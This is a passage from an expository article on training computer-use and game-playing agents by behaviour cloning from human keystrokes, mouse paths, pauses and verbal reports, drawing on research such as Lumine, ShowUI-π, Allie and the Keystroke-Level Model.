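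Yue and colleagues, who relied on more data and larger models instead, tested whether their clones used the picture. They replaced random frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the recorded actions alone, and measured how much the predictions changed. By this measure, scale helped except when the dataset was very small. A large change shows that a clone responds to the picture, though possibly to the wrong part of it.

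Hiding the past from the clone would prevent copying, but *Lumine* shows that it can also sharply reduce performance. Among the versions without written reasoning, the one that received recent frames and actions completed 10 of the 15 mission runs, while the one that received only the current frame completed one.

Good scores on recordings can also mislead for more mundane reasons. Yue and colleagues traced a gap between strong test results and poor play to video compression and to differences between two image-resizing functions whose outputs people could not tell apart.

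### Small errors over many steps

Short steps give a clone more chances to go wrong. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, meaning one that ends the attempt. Over the 24,000 actions needed for a diamond pickaxe, the chance of success is

0.999²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 4 in 100 billion. If the same task consisted of 20 high-level decisions, each with a 2% chance of a fatal error, the chance of success would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To do as well with key states, the clone could afford only one fatal error in about 59,000 actions.

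This comparison overstates the disadvantage of key states, because people and clones can correct most wrong keys. In Minecraft, collecting a log means holding the attack button for 60 frames. A clone with a 1% chance per frame of letting go would succeed on 55% of first attempts, and after a failure it would lose at most three seconds before it could try again. The comparison also overstates the advantage of the 20 decisions, because it assumes that something else carries them out perfectly, when each would still take about 1,200 key states to execute.

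The standard theoretical worry comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that a clone's errors can compound until its shortfall grows with the square of the task's length. If the clone errs with probability ε at each of T steps, and a mistake can spoil every step that remains, the expected loss can reach about

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

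Doubling the number of steps then quadruples the possible loss.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which this does not happen. They analyzed the log loss, which is the usual cloning objective. Summed over a recording, it measures how probable the clone considers the entire sequence of actions, so reducing it limits errors across the whole sequence. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and the clone uses one network for every step. The shortfall is then at most, up to a constant factor,

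R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, and R is the range of the total reward. T does not appear. If a task simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 whether the recording contains 20 actions or 24,000. The pickaxe calculation kept the error per action fixed, but a longer recording also gives the clone more examples to learn from.

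People fit these assumptions badly. The result requires the set of policies to include the demonstrator's own, which fails if the worker acts on a phone call that the clone never receives. People also respond to the same screen with different keys on different occasions. For such demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case if the possible reward grows with the number of steps. log|Π| may well also be larger for key states than for decisions, because the clone has to learn how to carry out each decision as well as which one to make. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, but the demonstrators were trained programs.

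A wrong key does less harm when it is easy to correct. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, μ, as the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator acts from then on. Because μ is a maximum, a single dangerous action can make it large. Typing 4810 takes the worker only a few keystrokes to fix, but emailing that figure to a client could ruin the task. When μ is small, an expert who corrects the clone during training can keep the shortfall from growing faster than linearly in T.

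A clone also has to know how to recover from mistakes. Key records help because they include people's corrections, though a clone trained on them may also learn to make the mistakes. Yue and colleagues collected more examples of recovery by letting a clone play while a person watched and took over when it got stuck. They trained only on the person's actions in these recordings, which made up less than 1% of their data.

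### Predicting several actions at once

A model can take fewer steps by predicting action chunks, which are runs of consecutive actions chosen together from one observation. Lumine receives an image every 200 milliseconds and predicts six key states from it, so it makes 18,000 predictions an hour instead of the 108,000 it would make if it predicted each key state separately. In one example from *Lumine*, the character dashes towards a treasure chest with Shift and W, then opens it with F, all within a single chunk.

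Chunks make copying less rewarding because a longer stretch is more likely to include a change. If a player changes keys twice a second, about one chunk in three contains a change, compared with one key state in fifteen. This may partly explain why Park and Levine's simulated robot arms did much better when they committed to 25 actions at a time.

A model that predicts actions in chunks cannot react to anything new until the current chunk ends. Lumine works from images that are about 200 milliseconds old, and its failures included late key presses and poor dodging. Wang, Pu and colleagues argue that a game controller should use the latest frame at every step, so TaskFrame does not use chunks. To keep its actions directed at the same goal, it reuses one representation of that goal from frame to frame.

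A chunk can still be full of repeats, but compression can remove them before the model predicts anything. A simple code could record "W for 60 frames" once instead of W sixty times. Consecutive entries in this code always differ, so copying the last entry would always be wrong. The code also keeps all the original's information about the player's intent, because software can convert it back into the same frames.

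Pertsch and colleagues developed FAST (2025), a robotics method for turning actions into tokens, the units that a language model predicts. Wang and colleagues cite it as one technique that makes control more efficient. *Lumine* cautions that robotics methods may not suit keyboards without changes. A robot's low-level movements mean little by themselves, but keys such as Shift have functions that a pretrained language model already knows a good deal about. Lumine therefore writes its actions as short text with one token per key, which keeps this knowledge usable and makes the output shorter than computer code.

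### Labeling keystrokes with a writer's purpose

In most games, researchers can only guess why a player pressed a key. Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to label writers' purposes directly in *ScholaWrite*. They recorded 61,504 writing actions by ten computer science graduate students working on five papers over four months. Annotators then assigned each action one of 15 intentions, such as generating ideas, producing text or improving clarity.

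These labels describe kinds of activity, which are less specific than intent. Two writers may both be improving clarity while trying to make opposite points. On a sample of 1,000 keystrokes, annotators agreed with a weighted F1 score of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels and gives common labels more weight. People who can see the text before and after an edit therefore often agree on its purpose. But the writers did not report their purposes as they typed, so the annotators could have agreed on the wrong one.

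Le and colleagues also asked models to predict the writer's next intention, using only the text before the edit. GPT-5 scored 0.41 without training on the data. BERT, a much older and smaller language model, scored 0.64 after training on it. Producing text accounts for 57% of all the actions, so if the test data have the same mix, always predicting it would score about 0.42, no worse than GPT-5. BERT had learned something about what writers do next. Neither score measures how much keystrokes would help predict intentions, because the models did not receive them.

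The recordings also leave out much of the planning. Le and colleagues point out that writers outline in other programs and develop ideas away from the computer. Only about 10% of the actions are labeled as planning, and in most of those the writer was typing ideas into the document.

In another test, a Llama model received the text before a single edit, along with the intention behind the edit, and had to produce the edited text. Training on the dataset raised the similarity between the model's output and the writer's version from 0.64 to 0.98 out of 1. However, one edit changes so little of a text that a model could score close to 1 by returning its input unchanged. Overall accuracy has the same weakness as a measure of game clones.

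Le and colleagues then had the model choose an intention and try to make a matching edit, 100 times in a row. The trained model switched between planning, drafting and revising in a more humanlike way than the original Llama did. But on average, only 16 of its 100 edits matched the intention it had chosen, compared with 38 for the original. All three human judges found the original's writing more fluent and coherent. In one edit labeled as improving clarity, the trained model turned a readable sentence about information overload into nonsense.

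## Mouse traces and clicks

Every mouse action has a location, unlike a keystroke. The office worker's click on D14 has a position, a button and a time. The mouse trace also includes the 33 frames of movement before the click, 19 towards D12 and 14 from there to D14. The spreadsheet ends up the same whichever route the pointer takes, so a clone could repeat this edit from the click alone. In other tasks the route affects the result, for example when someone draws a line with the button held down, or when a submenu closes because the pointer strays outside it.

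A click's coordinates are more precise than the choice behind them, since any pixel inside a spreadsheet cell selects the same cell. This makes clicks hard to score. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenCUA-32B, a computer-use model, on 256 recorded tasks in professional desktop software. Only 37.7% of the model's predicted positions were within 50 pixels of the demonstrator's. But a prediction 30 pixels off can still hit the right button, and one 10 pixels off can hit its neighbor, so human judges also checked 576 steps. The model chose the right action in 85.9% of them, but it found the right target in only 52.4% of the steps that needed a position.

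### Turning movement into units

Many clones choose each action from a finite list, but a pointer can move any number of pixels between two frames. For FDM-1, Standard Intelligence splits each frame's movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, scales them to the screen's width and height, and puts each part into one of 49 bins. The bins widen exponentially with the size of the movement, so small movements, which are more common, are recorded more precisely.

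Suppose the pointer can move up to 500 pixels in either direction in one frame. Each of 49 equal bins would cover about 20 pixels, so the model could not distinguish a 5-pixel adjustment from no movement. Exponential bins record small adjustments more precisely, but fast sweeps less precisely. An error of 20 pixels in a sweep matters less because the model can correct it in later frames.

With every movement, FDM-1 also predicts the position of the next click. Standard Intelligence reports that this helps produce accurate trajectories, but gives no results for a version without it. The extra prediction rewards the model for working out where a movement is going, which is a small part of the person's intent. But the label comes from later in the recording, so the person may not have chosen that position yet. For example, while the worker is moving towards D12, the label is already the position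 of the click on D14.

### The averaging problem

Bins also prevent an error that affects models trained to output a position as a single number. Suppose a menu lies between the pointer and D14 and opens whenever the pointer crosses it. Half the workers pass 60 pixels to the left of its center and half pass 60 pixels to the right. If the model outputs a horizontal position x, measured from the center of the menu, its average squared error is

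½(x + 60)² + ½(x − 60)² = x² + 3600

The mean squared error is lowest at x = 0, which takes the pointer straight through the menu. The error there is 3,600, compared with 7,200 for a model that always passes on the left, as half the workers did. Training therefore favors a route that no worker took. More recordings would not help, because the average position would stay the same.

A model with bins can assign about half the probability to the left, about half to the right and almost none to the middle, so sampling picks a route that people use. After the pointer moves left, the next frame shows it there, and the model can continue on that side. If the model chooses its horizontal and vertical bins independently, it can still mix two routes, just as a model that chooses each key independently can mix two players' key combinations.

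Generative models can avoid averaging without bins. Hu, Lin and Shou (2025), in *ShowUI-π*, present a pointer-control model that uses flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and gradually changes them into a path. A network learns how the numbers should change at each stage:

dâ/ds = v(â, s | o, Q)

Here â is the unfinished path, s is the stage, running from 0 to 1, o is the screen, Q is the instruction and v is the learned velocity. Training still uses squared error, but applies it to the velocity. At the start, the random numbers could become either route, so the best velocity is an average of the velocities towards each. As the numbers drift to one side, the route on that side becomes the more likely result and the velocity points more towards it. Different random numbers therefore lead to different routes, and few end in the middle.

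Hu and colleagues trained the same underlying model on the same 20,000 drags with three kinds of output, and measured how often the predicted endpoints fell close to the recorded ones. Flow matching scored 78.6%, diffusion (a related method that removes noise step by step) scored 47.3%, and coordinates written as text scored 0.4%. Averaging cannot explain these gaps, because all three methods can represent two separate routes. The complete ShowUI-π also scored 78.6%, so some of the difference may come from its additions to the training loss. One addition gives the start and end of a drag ten times the weight of the points between. In a test where the model controlled the pointer, this weighting raised success from 10.5% to 27.0%.

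### Curved paths and indecision

Psychologists use pointer paths to study how people choose. *Presuppositions of determiners are immediately used to disambiguate utterance meaning* describes an influential 2005 experiment by Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich. Participants moved the pointer into a box at the bottom of the screen, heard an instruction such as "Click on the candle!", and then moved to one of two pictures in the upper corners. According to *Online mouse cursor trajectories distinguish phonological activation by linguistic and nonlinguistic sounds*, their paths were less direct when the other picture showed candy, whose name starts with similar sounds, than when it showed a jacket. The experimenters took the paths' smooth curves as a sign that competition between the two words continuously influenced the hand's movement.

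Freeman and Ambady's MouseTracker software (2010) made such experiments easier to run and analyze. Its measures include the area between the pointer's path and a straight line, and how often the pointer changes direction. Freeman and Ambady suggested that the path may become less smooth and more complex when both options attract the hand at once.

*Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reports effect sizes from a replication of another early experiment, in which 60 people sorted 19 animals into classes. Paths bent further towards the wrong answer for atypical animals, such as the whale, which people had to classify as a mammal or a fish. Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) ranged from 0.26 for the delay before moving to 0.60 for the average distance from a straight line. Even at 0.60, the measurements for typical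 and atypical animals overlap a great deal, so one bent path is weak evidence that a person was undecided. Combining several measures adds less than it would if they were independent, because a single underlying factor accounted for 53% of the variation among them.

In *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks* (2009), van der Wel, Eder and colleagues questioned the step from smooth curves to continuous thought. A hand that sets off towards the candy and is corrected once halfway can also trace a smooth curve. Spivey, Dale and colleagues replied in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*, but newer data support part of the criticism. When Wulff and colleagues plotted the animal-sorting paths individually, most either went straight to the answer or went to the wrong answer and then turned back. The average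 is a gentle curve that few people drew, much like the route through the menu. Atypical animals mainly increased the share of paths that visited the wrong answer first. Wulff and colleagues see this as evidence that thought influences movement at intervals during a decision, not continuously.

The worker's abrupt turn at frame 271 looks more like a change of mind than a gradual pull between two cells. But people's paths also bend towards things they don't intend to choose. Lins and Schöner (2019), in *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task*, gave participants phrases such as "The blue item to the left of the red one" and asked them to move to the blue item. Their paths bent towards other blue items, but also towards red ones, although the red item in the phrase was only a landmark. The worker may likewise have used D12 to find the right row.

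These experiments also control many conditions that vary in office work. Participants start from the same place, see a few options in known positions and receive the crucial information at a known moment. In a screen recording from an office, a bend in the mouse's path could come from avoiding a menu or from the position of the worker's arm. With enough recordings, a clone could still learn that people often swing past a subtotal on the way to a total, and could reproduce the swing at the right frequency without weighing the two cells as options.

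### What merging raw events discards

Most computer-use agents are not trained on the pointer's full path, because software such as OpenCUA, by Wang and colleagues, keeps only the start and end points of each movement. If a worker moves towards a Delete button, changes their mind and clicks elsewhere, the data does not include the abandoned movement.

Hovering is a bigger problem for a clone because it can change the screen. Suppose the worker rests the pointer on D12 until a comment appears, reads it and then clicks D14. If the software merges these steps into one movement to D14, the recording may show a comment on the screen with no action that opened it, and the clone gets no example of hovering to read a comment. OpenCUA's action list includes moving the pointer without clicking, so the format could represent the hover if the merging rules preserved it.

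The path of a drag also disappears, leaving only its two ends. These are enough to reproduce dragging a file into a folder, but not a signature or the circular drag that rotates a picture in PowerPoint. Scrolling loses detail too, because the software adds up the turns of the wheel in each direction. A person who reads a page slowly and one who flicks past it can leave the same scroll action.

These formats are still common. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) lists actions for moving the pointer to a coordinate and dragging to a coordinate, neither of which specifies a path. It also has separate actions for pressing and releasing the button, so the agent could trace a curve with many short movements, but it would have to make a new prediction for each. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) calls the field's focus on clicks and on-screen controls "pervasive".

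Leaving out the mouse's path is reasonable for much office work. A clone trained without the swing past D12 will not waste time copying it, and the total will still be correct. The path matters for drawing and similar tasks, and for anyone who wants to learn what the worker considered before clicking.

### Datasets and models that keep the path

The *CUA-Suite* dataset contains about 55 hours of screen video at 30 frames a second, covering roughly 10,000 tasks in 87 programs. Nayak and colleagues contrast it with datasets that record only the final position of a click, and write that their logs include the pointer movements in between. In their example from the painting program Krita, however, each movement is a single step with one destination, and so is the drag that draws a circle. A clone would have to extract the finer path from the video.

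The example also shows how a recorded movement can be misread. The person moves the pointer to the circle tool and clicks it, and the log records this as two steps. A language model annotating the recording treated the movement as a failed attempt to select the tool. Nayak and colleagues excluded pointer movements from their own evaluation as merely preparatory. They propose training clones on the pointer paths but do not test this.

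ShowUI-π trains on pointer paths. It represents a drag as a series of pointer positions, each with the mouse button down or up, and a click as a drag with no movement. It rechecks the screen as it moves the pointer, so it can adjust a drag before releasing the button. Hu and colleagues compared it with general computer-use models on 505 drag tasks, including captchas.

| Task | Source of the training drags | ShowUI-π success | Best other model |
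|---|---|---|---|
| Moving files on the desktop | Scripts | 13% | 99% |
| Resizing and rotating in PowerPoint | Scripts | 23% | 21% |
| Video editing in Premiere Pro | People | 9% | 7% |
| Captchas | Scripts | 56% | 9% |
| Handwriting | Handwriting generator | 34% | 3% |
| All tasks | Mostly software | 27% | 22% |

ShowUI-π has only 450 million parameters, far fewer than several of its competitors. Its advantage was largest in handwriting and captchas, where a start and end point are often not enough, and it did far worse at moving files, where only those two points matter. The comparison favors ShowUI-π in some ways, since it was trained on the same five kinds of task and the other models had at most three attempts to act. The test also replays recorded screens and requires the pointer to stay close to the recorded path, so a different but valid route can fail.

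The results provide little evidence about learning from people, because software produced most of the drags. Only the Premiere Pro recordings came from human demonstrators, two students with video-editing experience, and ShowUI-π had its lowest success rate in Premiere Pro. FDM-1 learned from far more human movement, and another model supplied most of its action labels. However, Standard Intelligence did not compare FDM-1 with a version that received only clicks.

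None of these projects therefore shows that a clone gains from people's full pointer paths. A direct test would be to train two clones on the same human recordings, one with the complete paths and one with only their endpoints. Their accuracy in predicting the next click would show whether the paths help a clone infer intent, and their success on drawing tasks would show whether the paths help it act.

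### Meta's recordings of its staff

Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded its employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots. Business Standard does not give a sampling rate for the mouse movements, so it is unclear whether the recordings preserved full paths.

In an internal announcement, Meta said its models still lacked basic computer skills "like choosing from dropdowns and keyboard shortcuts". A pointer path could help with dropdowns, since some nested menus close if the pointer cuts a corner, but not with keyboard shortcuts, which don't involve the pointer.

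Employees could not opt out at first. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. In early June, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) described a memo seen by the BBC that let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to end the programme.

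The internal data leak led Meta to halt the whole programme later that month, Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) on June 22. Meta said it had suspended the programme, not cancelled it, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned.

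## Pauses and thinking time

In the event record, the office worker's deliberation appears only as 240 frames without input. A record of screenshots and GUI actions doesn't show the pause at all unless it includes timestamps or an explicit "wait" action. Research on computer use and on writing gives some idea of what people do during such pauses.

### A model with a term for thinking

*The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) proposes a way to predict how long an expert needs for a task on a computer. An analyst lists the small operations the task requires and adds up a standard time for each. Mental preparation is one of these operations, written M. The times below are the ones Kieras (1993) recommends in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, a guide for interface designers.

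| Operation | Standard time | Trace in an input log |
|---|---|---|
| K: press a key | 0.28 s for an average non-professional typist | Key events |
| P: point at something with the mouse | 1.1 s | Pointer movement |
| B: press or release the mouse button | 0.1 s | Button event |
| H: move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s | None |
| M: mental preparation | 1.2 s | None |
| W: wait for the computer | Varies | None |

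The spreadsheet task takes two key presses to copy, one pointer movement, a click and two more key presses to paste. If the worker keeps one hand on the keyboard and the other on the mouse, the physical part takes

4K + P + 2B = 1.12 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.42 seconds

In the recording, these movements take 2.1 seconds, including the swing past D12. An experienced user also needs one M to start the task and another to find D14, which brings the estimate to 4.8 seconds. The recording lasts 10.1 seconds, so more than five seconds remain unexplained by the model.

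Adding more Ms would fill the gap. Kieras advises doing this for beginners, who check every step and have to recall each command. With six Ms the estimate is 9.6 seconds, close to the actual time. But a beginner's Ms would be spread out between the key presses, while the worker's eight seconds come in a single pause. The total time fits both a slow beginner and an experienced worker with something to decide, and only the timing of individual events can distinguish them.

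Kieras also limits M to routine acts such as remembering a file name, and excludes lengthy problem-solving. *Physical and device models*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Auckland, divides a user's task into acquisition and execution, and the model covers only execution. Deciding whether to replace the old total at all would belong to acquisition.

The analyst also has to place the Ms by guessing how the user thinks about the task, rather than reading them from a log. Kieras calls choosing their number and position the hardest part of the method. Practiced users can think while they move, for instance by looking for an icon while reaching for the mouse, and this thinking leaves no pause.

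### What writers' pauses show

Writing researchers have long used pauses to study planning, and there is good evidence that the two are connected. Writers typically pause longer between sentences than between words, and longer between words than within them. *Exploring Second Language Writers' Pausing and Revision Behaviors* (Révész, Michel and Lee, 2019) describes an experiment by Chanquoy, Foulin and Fayol in which children and adults wrote endings for texts they had heard. Both groups paused for less time before writing when the ending was predictable or its syntax was simple.

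Révész and colleagues also recorded the keystrokes and eye movements of 30 advanced Chinese users of English as they wrote an essay, and interviewed 12 of them right afterwards about what they had been thinking. When the writers paused between larger units of text, they were more likely to look back at earlier text and to be doing higher-order work such as planning content. Pauses within and between words had more to do with finding and forming the words.

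However, people often plan without pausing. *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition* (Chukharev, Roeser and Torrance, 2025) cites a finding by Medimorec and Risko that students paused for less than a second before the first keystroke of 71% of their sentences. Similar people take longer than that to start writing the name of a familiar object, so the students must have planned at least part of many sentences while still typing the previous ones.

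Roeser, Conijn and colleagues (2025), in *Typing in tandem*, tested this idea on six sets of keystroke data from children and adults. If writers plan and then type, they argued, a single distribution should describe the intervals between keystrokes at a given kind of boundary. If writers plan while typing, the intervals should be a mixture of two:

f(t) = (1 − λ) f_fluent(t) + λ f_delayed(t)

Here t is the length of an interval, and λ is the share of intervals in which planning has fallen behind the fingers. The mixture described all six datasets better. On this view, a pause marks a place where planning was late, which may not be where most of it happened. An eight-second interval almost certainly belongs to the delayed group, but so do intervals in which someone is trying to remember a spelling.

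The length of a pause also depends on skill. Chukharev and colleagues had 39 students write essays in English, their first language, and in Spanish, which they were still learning. The students hesitated more often and for longer in Spanish. The essay topics were balanced across the two languages, so the extra time probably had more to do with the language than with the argument. In Spanish, the students also looked back at their text more often within and before words, even when they did not change anything. Chukharev and colleagues suggest that looking back reminded them what they had already decided to write next.

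Researchers do not agree on how long a pause must be to count as thinking. Hall, Baaijen and Galbraith (2022), in *Constructing theoretically informed measures of pause duration in experimentally manipulated writing*, note that many studies use a threshold of about two seconds and accept that any single pause above it might be a momentary distraction. They also describe an experiment by Baaijen and Galbraith in which longer pauses and shorter bursts of typing went with better essays among students who had first summed up their view in one sentence, but not among those who had made a detailed outline. A keystroke log that starts with the essay would not show which kind of preparation a student had done.

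### Four causes of the same eight seconds

Pauses are therefore informative when averaged over many writers and boundaries, but a clone has to predict what follows one particular pause. The worker's eight-second pause could have any of the causes below, or several at once.

| Cause | Evidence that might reveal it | What a clone needs to do at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the options | The worker's own report | Choose well, whether or not it waits |
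| Rereading the email | Eye tracking | Use the email's text |
| Distraction | Eye tracking or a report | Nothing |
| A slow program | Video of the screen | Wait until the program is ready |

Eye tracking can show whether the worker was reading the email or looking away from the screen. But Révész and colleagues point out that even keystrokes and eye movements together give no direct evidence of what a writer is thinking. A worker looking at D14 may be choosing between two cells or thinking about something unrelated to the task.

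The causes can also overlap. Kieras counts time as waiting only when the user cannot spend it on something else. If the spreadsheet takes five seconds to load while the worker spends eight seconds deciding, the loading adds nothing to the pause, although it would appear from the screen video to have caused most of it.

### Null actions and frozen clones

Minecraft players pause for a similar mixture of reasons. Baker and colleagues mention waiting for something in the game to finish, stopping between actions and getting a glass of water. They do not explain why their early clones chose null actions so much more often than the players did, but some arithmetic shows how easily this can happen.

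Suppose that people in one situation wait eight seconds on average, or 240 frames, and are equally likely to start acting in each frame. The chance of acting is then about 0.42% per frame. A clone that always picks its most probable action will never act, because doing nothing is over 99% likely in every frame. A clone that samples from its probabilities will wait eight seconds on average if it has learned the right chance. If the chance it has learned is half that, it will wait sixteen seconds on average, yet this mistake adds only about 0.0008 per frame to the training loss. After sixteen seconds, the clone is also in a longer pause than most pauses in its data, so it has few examples of people starting to act again after waiting that long.

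Baker and colleagues compared four ways of handling null actions in the training data: keeping them all, removing them all, removing only runs of three or more frames (at least 0.15 seconds), and removing only runs of 21 or more. Removing null actions generally helped, and the clone crafted every item they measured at a higher rate. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the alternatives, but they had already trained their largest models with every null action removed before they found this out, and they lacked the computing power to retrain them.

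They give no reason why the shortest gaps should stay in. One possible reason is to preserve double clicks, which players use in the game's menus to gather items of the same kind into one stack. A double click is recorded as a press, a frame without a press, and another press. If the mouse is still, the middle frame is a null action, and deleting it turns the double click into a button held down.

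The rule of three would leave 49 of the 303 frames in the worker's recording, or 1.6 seconds. Losing the hesitation may not matter for a clone that only has to get the work done, but the deleted frames also include every screen that people watched without touching anything. If the worker waits for a spreadsheet to load, the loading screen disappears from the training data. The clone then first meets a loading screen when it is in use, with no example of waiting, and may click where a cell is about to appear. It would be better to keep the null frames in which the program is busy and delete the rest, but the two look the same in the input log, so someone would have to label them from the video.

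### Predicting how long a chess player will think

Online chess games come with a more compact record of pauses, because the site stores the clock along with each move. A clone can then predict the thinking time as a single number instead of hundreds of null actions. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, did this with Allie, a model trained on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie receives the moves so far, both players' ratings and the time limit. It outputs a probability for each possible move, the number of seconds a person would think, and the expected result of the game. For each move, training reduces the sum

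−log p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

where m is the move the person played, t is the time they took, v is the final result, and t̂ and v̂ are Allie's predictions.

Allie's most probable move matched the person's in 55.7% of positions. The correlation between its predicted thinking times and the real ones was 0.697, so the predictions account for about half of the variation. That is a strong result for something as irregular as thinking time, but chess is a favorable case because everything the player needs to read is on the board and distraction uses up time on the clock.

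Allie tended to predict shorter times than people took, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the fact that most blitz moves take less than five seconds. Suppose players facing similar positions take two seconds nine times out of ten and 20 seconds the other time. A prediction of 3.8 seconds minimizes the squared error, but it is nearly twice the usual time and far short of 20 seconds. The same averaging problem sends a pointer through the middle of a menu. People who played against Allie also complained that it sometimes took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable.

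Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained a clone that predicts a distribution of thinking times for each legal move, in one-second steps, rather than a single average. It can therefore predict that a forced recapture will be quick and a risky sacrifice slow in the same position. The clone also receives both players' remaining time. Its predictions were off by 2.33 seconds on average, compared with 3.45 for a version with no information about time. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they took 1.2 seconds per move; the clone predicted 1.3 seconds, and the version without time information predicted 3.1. Thinking time therefore depends heavily on how much time a player has left, as well as on how much there is to think about.

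Dziwniel and Lu also found that the move helps predict the thinking time. When they replaced the person's move with an average over the moves the clone predicted as likely, the error rose from 2.33 to 2.43 seconds. So the length of a pause contains some information about what the player chose, though apparently not much beyond what can be inferred from the position. Neither clone learns from a record of the moves the player considered and rejected.

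### Does copying the pause copy the thought?

People stop to think at difficult points, so a clone has to recognize those points in order to pause there too. Allie's predictions show that a clone can do this. But a clone can recognize that a decision is hard without weighing the options, so pausing where people pause doesn't show that it has learned anything about how they deliberate. The simplest version of Allie, for example, computes its move and its thinking time together, from the same final layer of the network. If it then waits before moving, nothing happens during the wait that could change the move.

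Zhang and colleagues also built a version that runs a tree search, which tries out possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. The number of continuations it tries is proportional to the predicted human thinking time and averages 50 per move. The team compared the versions in online games, as part of a study with 2,412 human players. Strength is in Elo points, the standard chess rating, in which 2500 is about grandmaster level.

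| Version of Allie | Average gap between its strength and its opponents' | Its strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 2136 |
| The same search for every move | 80 | 2318 |
| More search where people would think longer | 49 | 2528 |

The two versions with search used the same amount of computation on average, so the gain came from searching more where people think longer. This is the best evidence that copied pauses can be useful. But the pauses only determined how much Allie searched in each position. Zhang and colleagues added the search procedure itself, which did not come from the recordings. The human timing also did not make Allie's moves more human overall, since both versions with search matched people's moves 55.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test other ways of distributing the search, such as searching more when the clone's probabilities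 are spread over many moves, so human thinking times may be just one of several workable measures of difficulty.

A clone that keeps its null actions might not need a separate search. It runs its network once per frame, so the worker's pause would give it 240 runs before it has to press Cmd+C. Most of these clones are transformers, which can use results from earlier frames in later ones. Training could reward useful calculation during the pause, because that calculation would improve the prediction at frame 241. Language models can get extra steps before answering in a similar way, through symbols without content called pause tokens. A clone trained on GUI actions has only one step for the same decision, unless it writes something first.

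In a standard transformer, every frame passes through the same number of layers, so extra frames allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of calculations that build on each other. Feeding the model's outputs back in can lengthen the chain, but a null action, unlike a written sentence, cannot hold an intermediate result for later steps to use. The clone's calculations during a pause may also have little to do with what the demonstrator was thinking. The clone could spend the eight seconds locating D14 while the worker spent them wondering whether to write back to the manager.

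Researchers could test whether a clone computes anything while it waits by holding the screen still before a choice and varying the number of null frames. If the choices don't improve with more frames, the clone has probably learned only to wait. The researchers would have to train it on pauses of random length, because in real recordings a long pause may itself be a clue to what the person did next. They would also have to score the choices by whether they were correct, not only by whether they matched a person's.

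Researchers would need reports from the demonstrators to find out whether the clone weighs the same options as people do. Suppose many workers say that they thought about writing back before they corrected the total. Researchers could train a probe to detect that option in the clone's internal activity during the pause, then strengthen the activity and see whether the clone becomes more likely to open a reply. Even a positive result would apply only to the options that workers typically consider. If two workers consider different things but pause for the same time and make the same edit, their recordings are identical, and no clone trained on them could learn which worker had considered what.

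## Language as an action and as a record of reasons

A sentence in a clone's training data can be the action itself, which another model then carries out, or it can be a note on why someone took an action of another kind. The office worker, for example, could say what the eight-second pause was for.

### Sentences as actions

A clone that acts in language might output "Replace the total in D14 with the figure from the email" and leave the clicks and keystrokes to a second model. TaskFrame divides the work this way between a planner and a controller. Actions written as language can be as fine-grained as "press Cmd+C" or as coarse as "correct the total". The second model has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves open. If the clone writes only "correct the total", the controller has to choose between D14 and E14, possibly without any other information about the task.

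Language also makes a clone's errors harder to measure. Suppose workers are equally likely to choose D14 or E14, and have ten equally common ways of phrasing each choice. The lowest possible average loss is then

log₂ 2 + log₂ 10 ≈ 1 + 3.3 = 4.3 bits per sentence

More than three quarters of this loss comes from the wording, so a clone could improve its score a good deal by learning people's favorite phrases without getting better at choosing the cell.

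### Who produces the note

A note about reasons accompanies the recorded action instead of replacing it. What it can add depends on where it comes from.

| Who produces the note | Can it add information about this worker's intent? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The worker, while acting | Yes, including options the worker rejects | Gaps, and changes in how the worker thinks |
| The worker, afterwards | Yes, if the worker knows and remembers | A plausible reason in place of the real one |
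| A model, from the recording | No | A fluent reason that nobody had |

The last row follows from the data-processing inequality, because the model computes its note from the recording. But the note can still contain other useful information that the model learned elsewhere, such as what totals are for or how spreadsheets usually work. So a clone may perform better after training on model-written reasons even if those reasons don't match what people were thinking.

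### What people can report

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the moment, and that voicing those thoughts may slow them down but does little to change the course of their thinking. They considered asking for explanations riskier, because people may then think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Fox, Ericsson and Best supported this distinction in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while instructions to explain tended to improve it.

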